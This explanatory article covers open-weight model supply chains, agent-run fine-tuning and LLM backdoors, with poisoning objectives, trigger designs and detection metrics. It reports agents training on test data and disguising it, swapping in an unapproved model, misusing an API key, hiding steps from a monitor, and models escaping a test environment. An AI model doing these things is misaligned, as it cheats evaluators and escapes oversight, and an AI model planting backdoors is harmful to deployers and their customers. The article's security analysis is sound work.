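# Automated fine-tuning, poisoned datasets and trust in open-weight AI models

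## Open-weight models and the chain from developer to user

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People usually find these models on a model hub, a website for publishing and downloading models and datasets. The largest hub is Hugging Face. Organisations that download a model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to make it better at their particular work.

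AI agents, meaning language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can now write a dataset, train a model on it and hand over the finished model. A dataset can teach a model things its user never asked for. Someone can deliberately design the examples so that the model behaves well in ordinary use and misbehaves only when a certain word, topic or situation appears in the input. Whether an organisation can rule this out for a model it has downloaded depends on what a model file is and how many people have had the chance to alter that file.

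### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that uses a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The code for this arithmetic is short, and whether a model writes good French or nonsense depends almost entirely on the values of its weights. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 27 billion weights, which take up some 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

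A developer who trains a model from nothing starts with random weights. A fine-tuner starts with a finished checkpoint. Both usually measure the model's error with the same formula, the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the weights, x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the training text, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of a penalty for each token, which is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. For each weight, the training program calculates which direction would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, writes the step as θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where α sets its size. Fine-tuning consists of many such steps.

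The formula includes the dataset but not anyone's intentions. If bad advice comes just after a certain product name in some of a company's customer-service examples, giving that advice after the name lowers the model's loss, so the training program adjusts the weights to make that response more likely. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that entirely harmless examples could damage the safety training a model's developer had given it.

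A full fine-tune can change every weight and produces a new checkpoint as large as the old one. An adapter is much smaller because the trainer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of new parameters. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the best-known method, the trainer adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a frozen table of weights W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A, at a width of 16, hold 131,000 between them, less than one per cent as many. People can therefore train adapters cheaply and share them as small files, although an adapter does nothing without the model it was made for.

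An adapter's small size is a poor guide to how much it can change a model's behaviour, since the trainer fits it with the same loss and the same kind of data as in full fine-tuning. The recipient can remove a separate adapter and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. That is no longer possible once somebody adds the adapter's update BA to the base weights W and saves the sum, which looks like any other full checkpoint.

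### From developer to deployer

Take Qwen3.8-27B again, and suppose that an insurance company wants a version of it that drafts replies to claims.

Alibaba, as the developer, chose the training data and ran the training, so it could have put any behaviour into the model. The next party receives the weights, a configuration file and usually a model card (a page of documentation). The training data rarely comes with them, and "open" generally refers only to the weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included the full data recipe.

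The insurer hires a consultancy to do the fine-tuning. The consultancy might take some of the training examples from a public dataset and buy or generate the rest. The data supplier never touches the weights but can still change the model through the examples. In the survey by Li, Liu and colleagues, this is the most common assumption about what an attacker can do. The dataset is text, so the consultancy's staff could check it by reading it, but its size is the main obstacle.

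The fine-tuner has more power than the data supplier, because it picks the starting checkpoint and the data and can also edit weights directly, without a dataset. The next party in the chain gets a checkpoint or an adapter, plus whatever the fine-tuner chooses to write about it, which is often not much. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a model card for 67 per cent of them. Cards also tended to get shorter from parent model to derivative, with more template and machine-generated text. The hub shows a model's parent using a tag in its metadata, so a model's provenance (the record of where it came from and what people did to it) is largely the uploader's own account.

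A model often passes from the fine-tuner to the user through a repackager, who merges it with other models, compresses it, or both. Merging means combining the weights of several models into one. The simplest way is to average two models with the same layout, number by number. This needs no training data, so a person can merge models without having seen any of the examples they were trained on. Compression, or quantization, means storing each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight instead of two bytes shrinks Qwen3.8-27B from 54 gigabytes to about 14, which fits on a single good graphics card. Because rounding changes the stored numbers throughout the file, the recipient can no longer check the copy by comparing it number for number with the developer's original. A repackager could make other changes at the same time, and this comparison would not reveal them.

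Download counts on Hugging Face's *Models* page show that repackaged models can be far more popular than the originals, and in such cases the typical downloader never handles the file that the developer released. A new model named flint had 14,000 downloads from its developer's own repository, while a converted copy from Unsloth, an account that specialises in such copies, had 178,000. For one version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the Chinese developer's original had 117,000 downloads and a single third-party copy had 1.38 million. An individual's variant of Qwen3.8-27B, with "Heretic", "Uncensored" and "NEO-CODER" in its name, had 1.73 million.

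The hub stores all of this and serves it to anyone who asks. Publishers can replace the files in their own repositories, so two downloads under the same name, a month apart, may contain different weights. The hub's operator or an intruder with enough access could also replace a file. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* recounts an intrusion in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Signatures can help a downloader verify a file's integrity, meaning that it is exactly the file its publisher released.

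The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, is at the end of the chain. Here, that is the insurer. It has the model's weights and a page of description, and it can observe how the model responds to the inputs it thinks to try. It can't see Alibaba's data, the consultancy's choices or the repackager's work unless somebody volunteers the information, and the insurer's customers see only the model's replies.

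### How much reuse there is

Hugging Face hosted 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million by the end of July, according to the hub's summer report, as cited in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The live counter on the hub's page has since reached 3,192,960. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the hub's new repositories, according to the autumn report, as relayed in *Hugging Face报告* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). That count covers datasets and small applications as well as models.

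A large share of open-weight models descends from a few families. Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 models derived from Qwen in March, in its spring report. The count was 151,448 in August, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research, and more than 170,000 in the autumn report. Alibaba's own figure, reported by Fortune (2026) in August, was over 300,000. The two sides probably define derivatives differently, since Hugging Face's spring figure rose above 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

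Laufer and colleagues examine one family, IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, so all later models descended from one of those two. Anything planted in the one with more descendants could have reached much of the family. Long chains do reach some users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

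Hardly anyone uses most of the three million models, which makes those models unlikely sources of harm. The summer report found that 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of repositories, or roughly 44,000, accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Even among larger models, few attract likes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected the records of 2,669,509 public model repositories in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least about six months old and at least 300 mebibytes in size, only 66,909 had two or more likes. Download counts can also overstate use. They record requests for files, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains, and one automated process can make many requests without anyone using the model.

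Professional use is nonetheless widespread. According to Mozilla figures cited in Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used open models. Of those users, 51 per cent got them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla attributed the gap largely to tooling and trust. Large companies also build on other people's weights. According to the summer report, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, compressions or other adaptations of Chinese models.

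### BadNets, and why weights are unlike source code

Data poisoning means deliberately preparing training data so that a model trained on it learns something its user does not want. A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

The worry that a backdoor could pass along a supply chain to a model's users goes back to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. The researchers considered customers who pay someone else to train a neural network or who download a finished one. In their best-known demonstration, they trained a traffic-sign classifier on data that included a small number of mislabelled images of stop signs with a yellow square on them. The network then mistook stop signs with the yellow square for speed-limit signs. It recognised ordinary signs about as well as a clean network did,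 so a customer who tested it only on ordinary photographs would have accepted it. The backdoor still caused errors after the researchers retrained the network for a different set of signs, which is roughly what anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model does today. These were small image classifiers, and the researchers controlled every step, so the work showed that the attack was possible but not whether anyone had tried it on a published model.

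Software has had backdoors for much longer, and programmers can look for them by reading the source code. If a program grants access to anyone who types a certain password, a line of the code compares the input with that password. Reviewers may take a long time to find the line, or miss it, but a person can read it. A model's weights contain no such line. The rule about the yellow square is stored as slightly different values across a great many numbers, most of which also help the model recognise ordinary signs. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, describe the difference between a harmless model and a malicious one as a subtle change in numerical weights that is nearly impossible to spot by conventional scanning.

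Running a model on an input shows what it outputs, but nobody has a general method for examining a model's weights and listing the inputs that make it misbehave. Testing every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

Some model files contain ordinary malicious code, which is a separate problem. Older formats such as Python's pickle can run commands as soon as someone loads the file. Verma and Patel cite the security company JFrog, which counted 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face. Scanners can look for such code, and a format that stores only numbers keeps it out, but neither measure affects how those numbers make the model behave.

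A model is harder to check than compiled software, although both come as files that few people can read. A suspicious software customer can ask for the source code, compile it and compare the results. The nearest equivalent for a model is the training data together with the exact training procedure, which developers seldom release. Even a customer who had both would need to pay for the training run again, and would still have to work out what the model had learned from the examples.

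## Fine-tuning a model without human help

The insurer's consultancy could have people do its fine-tuning. They would choose a starting checkpoint, assemble the examples, run the training and look at the results. In an automated fine-tuning pipeline, a person only states the goal, and an AI agent does all of this work and returns a model.

Fine-tuners have long automated parts of the job. A fixed training script runs the same steps every time on a dataset and checkpoint that a person has chosen. Automatic tuning tries many combinations of settings, such as the size of each training step, and keeps the combination with the best score. A person still supplies the data and chooses the range of settings to try. In *TREX*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such tools as limited to predefined search spaces or to single components of the work.

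A formula in *TrainExplorer* (2026) helps to make the difference exact:

s* = arg max_s E(θ_s)

Here s is a recipe for obtaining data and training the model, θ_s is the resulting weights, and E is their score on a fixed test. The goal of the search is to find s*, the recipe with the highest score. In automatic tuning, s covers a few settings, while in an automated pipeline it covers any data the agent can download or write and any training code it can run. Either way, the search depends only on E, so properties of the model that the test doesn't measure don't affect which model is chosen.

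### The stages of a run

An agent's instructions can be very short. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), they name a model and a test, ask for the highest possible score, set a time limit and a few prohibitions, and tell the agent never to ask the user for feedback. The agent then has to work out what the test requires. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorted one agent's actions by time and found that the agent spent much of the first two hours running the untrained model and matching prompts and answer formats to the test.

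Agents next search the web and Hugging Face for training datasets that resemble the task, and sometimes write examples themselves. In one of Rank and colleagues' runs, an agent preparing a model for medical conversations made up patients' questions, including one about several days of headaches, and then wrote the answers.

The agent may then filter the data. AutoTrainess, Yu and colleagues' system, has an explicit step for this, in which the agent checks that the examples fit the test's format and removes garbled text, duplicates, unrealistic synthetic examples and possible leaks from the test. It then approves the dataset, rebuilds it or looks for another source. These are quality checks, so a fluent, correctly formatted example written for a harmful purpose could pass all of them.

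Agents usually train the model by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, using the cross-entropy loss. Every agent that Rank and colleagues tested relied mainly on this method, although some tended to use LoRA adapters and others changed all the weights. Only agents running on Anthropic's Claude models added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can verify.

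The agent then scores the new checkpoint, reads some of the wrong answers and decides what to change. It can repeat this loop many times a day. In the runs that Yu and colleagues analysed, the agent continued from an earlier trained checkpoint 322 times and went back to the original model 133 times. A dataset from an early round can therefore still affect the final weights after the agent has moved on to other data. To deliver the model, the agent copies the best checkpoint into an agreed folder.

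### Ten hours on one graphics card

PostTrainBench measures how well AI agents fine-tune models without human help. In each run, an agent gets one small base model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics card that rents for about three dollars an hour. A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. According to the research group Epoch AI, the agent gets no starter code, predefined strategy or human interaction.

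Rank and colleagues used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. The seven tests cover school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, medical dialogue, creative writing and function calling, which means turning a request into a correct command for a software tool. For comparison, the researchers also scored the official instruction-tuned versions, which the models' developers had trained as assistants.

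In the March 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the untrained models and 51.1 per cent for the official versions. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained models' average to 18.1 per cent, only 5.1 points below the agent's.

Results also varied widely between tests, which the average doesn't show. Closing the whole gap between the base and official models on any one test adds about 6.2 points to the weighted average. Opus 4.6 closed nearly nine tenths of the gap on function calling, about an eighth on competition mathematics and less than a tenth on creative writing.

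Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on individual benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's own instruction-tuned version scored 67 per cent. Google had built its version as a general assistant rather than for this test. However, Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3-3B specifically for tool use, and an agent still beat its version by 91 per cent to 84. One reason for caution is that GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test data with three of the four base models. An AI judge checked for this, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. The 89 per cent presumably comes from a run that passed, but Rank and colleagues note that the judge can make mistakes.

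They also published a condensed record of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test that asks a model to complete short Python functions. The agent first tried the base model on 20 problems, and it solved none. The agent then searched the web for a programming dataset and wrote a training script, with a filter that removed any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the test. Its first attempt at training used 203,178 examples and was 38 per cent complete when the command timed out after almost six hours. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a round of training.

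The resulting model would not load. The agent traced the error to a missing configuration file and downloaded the file from Google's repository, after which the model scored 28.7 per cent. A further round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 per cent, and the agent copied that version into the delivery folder. The run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. The agent's API fees were $4.62, and the whole job cost about $30 including rental of the graphics card. The record does not show a person choosing the dataset or looking at the examples at any point.

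Scores have risen quickly since. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 per cent for the best agent, and *TrainExplorer* cites a public result of 36.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Agents with a research routine

Agents working alone tend to settle on one approach and adjust it. Three research systems try to improve on this by giving the agent a routine, each based on a different idea of what a lone agent lacks.

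TREX, from Ma and colleagues, divides the work between a Researcher, which reads papers and plans experiments, and an Executor, which writes the code and runs it on a cluster. The system treats the experiments as a tree, where each new experiment branches off from an earlier one. To pick the experiment v to build on next, it calculates

UCT(v) = Q_v/N_v + c·√(ln N_P(v) / N_v)

Q_v is the total reward from v, N_v is the number of times the search has visited v, and N_P(v) is the number of times it has visited the experiment that v came from. The first term is larger for experiments that scored well, the second is larger for those the search has rarely followed up, and c sets the balance between the two.

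Ma and colleagues tested TREX on ten tasks from fields such as law, chemistry and finance, starting from Qwen3-1.7B and allowing at most 20 rounds of experiments. TREX improved the model on all ten. On generating molecules from written instructions, the score rose from 0.182 to 0.681, above the 0.642 of a Qwen model more than a hundred times larger. On general computer science questions, the score rose only from 0.532 to 0.581, while the larger model scored 0.853. Human experts' fine-tunes had raised the molecule score by 0.189 and 0.139, but they started from different models, so the comparison is loose.

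When TREX used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the Researcher, about 70 per cent of its attempts after the first round changed the data, and the rest changed the training method. Roughly one attempt in five improved the result.

AutoTrainess aims to prevent avoidable engineering mistakes by agents, such as formatting conversations wrongly or losing track of which checkpoint to test. It gives the agent fixed procedures for data, training, evaluation and record-keeping. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex program, these procedures raised the PostTrainBench score from 23.2 to 26.9 per cent. This gain is hard to interpret on its own because other measurements without the procedures gave 20.2 and 19.0 per cent, so the baseline scores vary by about as much as the gain. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, is more convincing, with the score rising from 12.1 to 19.6 per cent.

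TrainExplorer is designed to avoid sticking to one approach. A planning agent consults a library of more than 300 papers and lists possible strategies. An Idea agent then proposes an experiment, a Builder runs it and a Critic compares the result with that of the previous experiment. Each experiment changes only one component of the data or training, so that the Critic can identify the cause of any change in the score. The system switched strategy between consecutive training runs 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. With both systems running on the model GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 per cent and Claude Code 31.7 per cent. On one base model, removing the planning lowered TrainExplorer's score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6.

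| What did the training | PostTrainBench score (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base models) | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Nothing, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| AutoTrainess with GPT-5.4 | 26.9 | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
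| The developers (official versions) | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

### The same loop as a repair tool

The loop can target bad behaviour as well as skills. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to correct ten common failures in models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

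For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring model then read the code and could refuse it. If the code passed, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, a separate program scored it, and all five agents could see the outcome. On each test b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

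closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

For each failure, the researchers took the geometric mean of the scores from three to five tests. This mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing the behaviour on one test and ignoring the others.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success). These methods also beat the untrained models on ten other tests that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. But the humans had only one try, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues put the agents' cost at about $4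 an hour in API fees and the researchers' pay at $150 an hour.

A separate trial used a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. According to Anthropic, the agent closed 65 per cent of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. The tests covered only the ten chosen failures, so they are weak evidence of the model's overall behaviour, but they show that an agent may need few examples to change particular behaviours in a very large model.

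### Why narrow goals are easier, and what that means for misuse

Function calling is a good skill for an agent to train into a model, because a program can quickly check whether a command is right and public datasets contain plenty of similar examples. Much of the early gain comes from teaching the model to follow instructions and format answers correctly rather than from adding knowledge. The base models averaged 8.5 per cent on the graduate science test, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they often didn't answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching these skills could bring an agent to around 30 per cent overall, and that going much further would take more advanced methods.

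General quality is much harder for an agent to optimize than a single score. A developer's official version has to converse, reason, handle many languages and refuse dangerous requests, and no single score covers all of that. An agent with ten hours and one target can let everything else get worse without lowering its score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents' work on research tasks without clear criteria is hard to supervise, and that this could lead to safety assessments that are convincing but wrong.

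The 12-point gap between TrainExplorer and the official models matters little to someone who wants to misuse a pipeline, because they can download an official model and change one thing about it. Adding a backdoor is a narrow goal, and a program can often measure both how reliably the trigger works and how normally the model behaves without it.

PostTrainBench scores only the target test, so it does not check whether the model still behaves normally elsewhere. The experiments by Chen and colleagues did this in part, using a scoring program that rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The agents still found ways to repair the one behaviour they were working on. The same kind of loop can do damage with a different score, and an agent in a research system called AutoBackdoor has already produced backdoored models.

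An agent might refuse a request to insert a backdoor. Rank and colleagues propose testing this but give no results. A company that sells access to an agent might also notice such a job and stop it. That safeguard is missing when the agent runs on an open-weight model, as AutoTrainess did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though its scores were lower. *TrainExplorer* acknowledges that easier adaptation also helps people who want harmful models, and recommends that humans review trained models before sensitive uses.

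### The human checks that disappear

Misuse can happen even when the person running the pipeline has no bad intentions. A consultant who picks a dataset by hand may look up who published it, read a few dozen examples and ask a colleague about anything strange. Someone else may review the training code or ask why the project has switched to another checkpoint. None of these checks is very reliable, but an automated pipeline can drop them all, leaving the score as the main reason to accept or reject the agent's work. The failures that Rank and colleagues recorded give some idea of what can then go unnoticed.

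The most common violation was training on the test, which the instructions forbade. In an audit of newly added agents, the judge flagged 23 cases across five of them. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 flags in 84 runs. One agent loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times. In another case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

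Two of the cases look more like misplaced trust. The function-calling test is on Hugging Face in a subset labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used it as training data, apparently because of the label. Opus 4.6 downloaded a public programming dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval. The unwanted material was only test questions, but an agent that accepts a dataset because of its name and apparent relevance could take in poisoned examples the same way. If those examples didn't lower the score, nothing in the loop would lead the agent to remove them.

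Agents also made unapproved choices about the model itself. After several failed attempts to train the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's ready-made instruction-tuned model instead. It explained the substitution in a script comment, which a customer who received only the weights would not have seen. The substitute was a harmless official model, but the same step could bring in a stranger's checkpoint that already contains a backdoor. In another run, Gemini 3 Pro changed the model type in a configuration file so that the scoring program would apply a different conversation format, and mentioned this in its final message.

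The API key case shows how an instruction can lose its effect over a long run. The researchers had supplied an OpenAI key for scoring only. About two and a half hours in, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after hours of garbled results, it used the key for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could process.

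Stricter supervision seems to reduce cheating but not eliminate it. Chen and colleagues had a monitor approve all code before training, and still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built data to imitate the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor. Anthropic believes it caught most cases because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

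Both groups of researchers could investigate because they had kept the agents' code and transcripts. A deployer who receives only a checkpoint has neither, and depends on whoever ran the pipeline to record what the agent used and share that record.

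## What counts as a backdoor

A deployer who has only a checkpoint can run the model and count how often it misbehaves. The formal definition of a backdoor is based on such counts, taken with and without a trigger. These counts don't show whether anybody planted the behaviour, and people often use the word "backdoor" before settling that question.

### Two rates and a comparison

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained agents to take a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, whenever a trigger appeared. They scored each backdoor with two conditional probabilities:

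ASR = P(S | T⁺)

FTR = P(S | T⁻)

The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the model shows the planted behaviour (S) when the input contains the trigger (T⁺), and the false trigger rate (FTR) is how often it does so when the input does not (T⁻). The backdoors in these experiments had an ASR of about 100 per cent and an FTR of about 0 per cent. The researchers also measured utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. Before tampering, Qwen3-8B completed only 50 to 69 per cent, depending on the type of task, so a score of 60 per cent after tampering could mean some damage or none.

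*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user. The resulting model says that the capital of Peru is Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes first and the user has suggested Quito. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 1 and, if well hidden, leaves accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged at about 0.88.

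An attacker therefore has two goals, which the standard formula in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) combines:

θ_bd = arg min_θ { (1 − α) · E_clean[L(f(x, θ), y)] + α · E_poison[L(f(x̂, θ), yᵗ)] }

Here x is an ordinary input with correct answer y, while x̂ is an input containing the trigger and yᵗ is the answer the attacker wants. L is the training loss, E is an average over examples, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Lowering the first term keeps the model behaving normally on ordinary inputs, and lowering the second trains it to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.

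Neither rate means much without the corresponding rate in the unmodified model. Suppose that the insurer's model sometimes wrongly tells customers that their policy doesn't cover a claim, and that somebody suspects a link with one particular garage. Tests give these error rates:

| | Unmodified model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that mention the garage | 2% | 96% |
| Other claims | 2% | 2% |

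The effect of the fine-tuning is the change in the gap between the two rows:

Δ = (ASR − FTR)_fine-tuned − (ASR − FTR)_unmodified = 0.94 − 0 = 0.94

Now suppose that Alibaba's unmodified model already made the error on 90 per cent of claims mentioning the garage, perhaps because the garage's invoices resemble those for work that policies exclude. The fine-tuned model's two rates are the same as before, but Δ is only 0.94 − 0.88 = 0.06, so the consultancy's training added little to the existing fault.

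The insurer would probably not notice the backdoor from its total number of errors. If one claim in a thousand mentions the garage, 10,000 claims include ten that do. On average, the fine-tuned model gets 9.6 of those ten and 199.8 of the others wrong. That is about 209 errors, compared with 200 for the unmodified model, and chance alone typically moves such a total by about 14. The error rates also describe only one checkpoint, and some backdoors stay inactive until somebody trains the model further.

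### Fixed strings, topics and situations

The fixed string "Quartz ledger:" suits an attacker because nobody is likely to type it by accident during testing. But a person who has the training data can look for odd phrases that recur beside wrong answers, then search for every example that contains a suspect phrase. They can also block the phrase in the model's inputs.

A trigger made of several pieces of text is harder to find. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a composite attack that puts keys in different parts of a prompt and works only when all of them are present. Such triggers are also less likely to be activated by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), one-word triggers activated the backdoor on 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of everyday queries, depending on the model, while two-word triggers did so on 0.3 per cent or less. The attack succeeded more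 than 94 per cent of the time in every configuration, and scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1 per cent.

A trigger can also be a property of the whole input. Huang and colleagues used places, ranges of internet addresses, the language of a request and a formal, bureaucratic tone as triggers. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, used the project that the code belonged to. Mada trained five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to repair bugs. The models also inserted a harmless marker line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

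Each model inserted the line in all 613 kernel tests and in none of the 328 others, which included code from other operating systems' kernels. The unmodified models never inserted it. Most of the kernel tests used files absent from the training data, so the models had learned something more general than a list of file names. However, there were only four such files, and zero insertions in 328 tests is consistent with an underlying false trigger rate of up to about 0.9 per cent.

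A text search for this trigger would need a string that appears only in kernel code. Kernel files have recognizable paths, function names and coding styles, but no single one of these defines the trigger, and the model can respond to many of them together. Someone who already suspects the Linux kernel can test the idea in minutes. Anyone else would have to try every topic, place, profession, language and date that an attacker might have chosen, along with their combinations. Filtering the inputs doesn't help either, because a request to fix a kernel bug is an ordinary request.

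Topics also make both rates less exact, because somebody has to decide, for example, whether a driver maintained outside the official kernel counts as kernel code. They make the backdoor easier to discover too, because ordinary users bring them up. A Linux developer who reads the patches closely could find the extra line on the first day.

### Conditional, hidden and intended

Calling a behaviour a backdoor usually implies that it is conditional, that the user doesn't know about it, and that somebody intended it. The two rates can show only that it is conditional. Whether it is hidden depends on what the publisher disclosed and what a user could notice. The best evidence of intention is a record of what people did, such as the training data or their messages. An arbitrary trigger is also some evidence of intention, since no ordinary dataset would teach a model to give wrong answers after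 "Quartz ledger:". A trigger is much weaker evidence if it is a topic that people already write about in a peculiar way.

A model might recommend one brand of running shoe whenever running comes up, much like the brand-recommendation models that an agent produced in *AutoBackdoor* (2025). This behaviour depends on the topic, but the unmodified model might already name the market leader in 40 per cent of its answers about running because the web is full of praise for it. If fine-tuning raises this to 95 per cent, an attacker may be responsible, or a careless fine-tuner may have copied too many examples from one shop's website. Users can see the brand name in the answers, but they can't tell whether somebody arranged the recommendation. If the model card announces that a shoe company trained the model to promote its products, the model is an advertisement rather than a backdoored model, even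 though its weights and both rates are the same.

Openly removing a model's refusals is also different from planting a backdoor. One common method, called abliteration, edits the weights to suppress refusals. A publisher who puts "Uncensored" in the model's name has made the change intentionally and disclosed it, though a deployer may still have good reasons to reject the model.

However, the label covers only what the publisher changed. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that abliteration did not remove a bias about Taiwan that depends on the script of the question. The paper also cites a benchmark on which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, passed all ten questions in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan, but only one in Simplified characters, used in mainland China. Someone testing only in English would never see this large difference between scripts. China openly requires public AI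 services to follow "core socialist values", so a political slant is no secret. The dependence on script could be an accident, since a model learns Simplified characters largely from mainland text.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

Intent is harder to judge when the behaviour would obviously serve somebody's interests. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike, an American security company, combined 50 programming tasks with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers ran each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model, and had another language model grade the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, the grader identified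 vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt did not describe the customer, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is a relative figure. If 27.2 per cent is treated as the attack success rate and 19 per cent as the false trigger rate, they are only 8 points apart, compared with 100 in Mada's experiment. About seven in ten of the flawed programs for Tibet would be expected even if the prompts had not mentioned Tibet.

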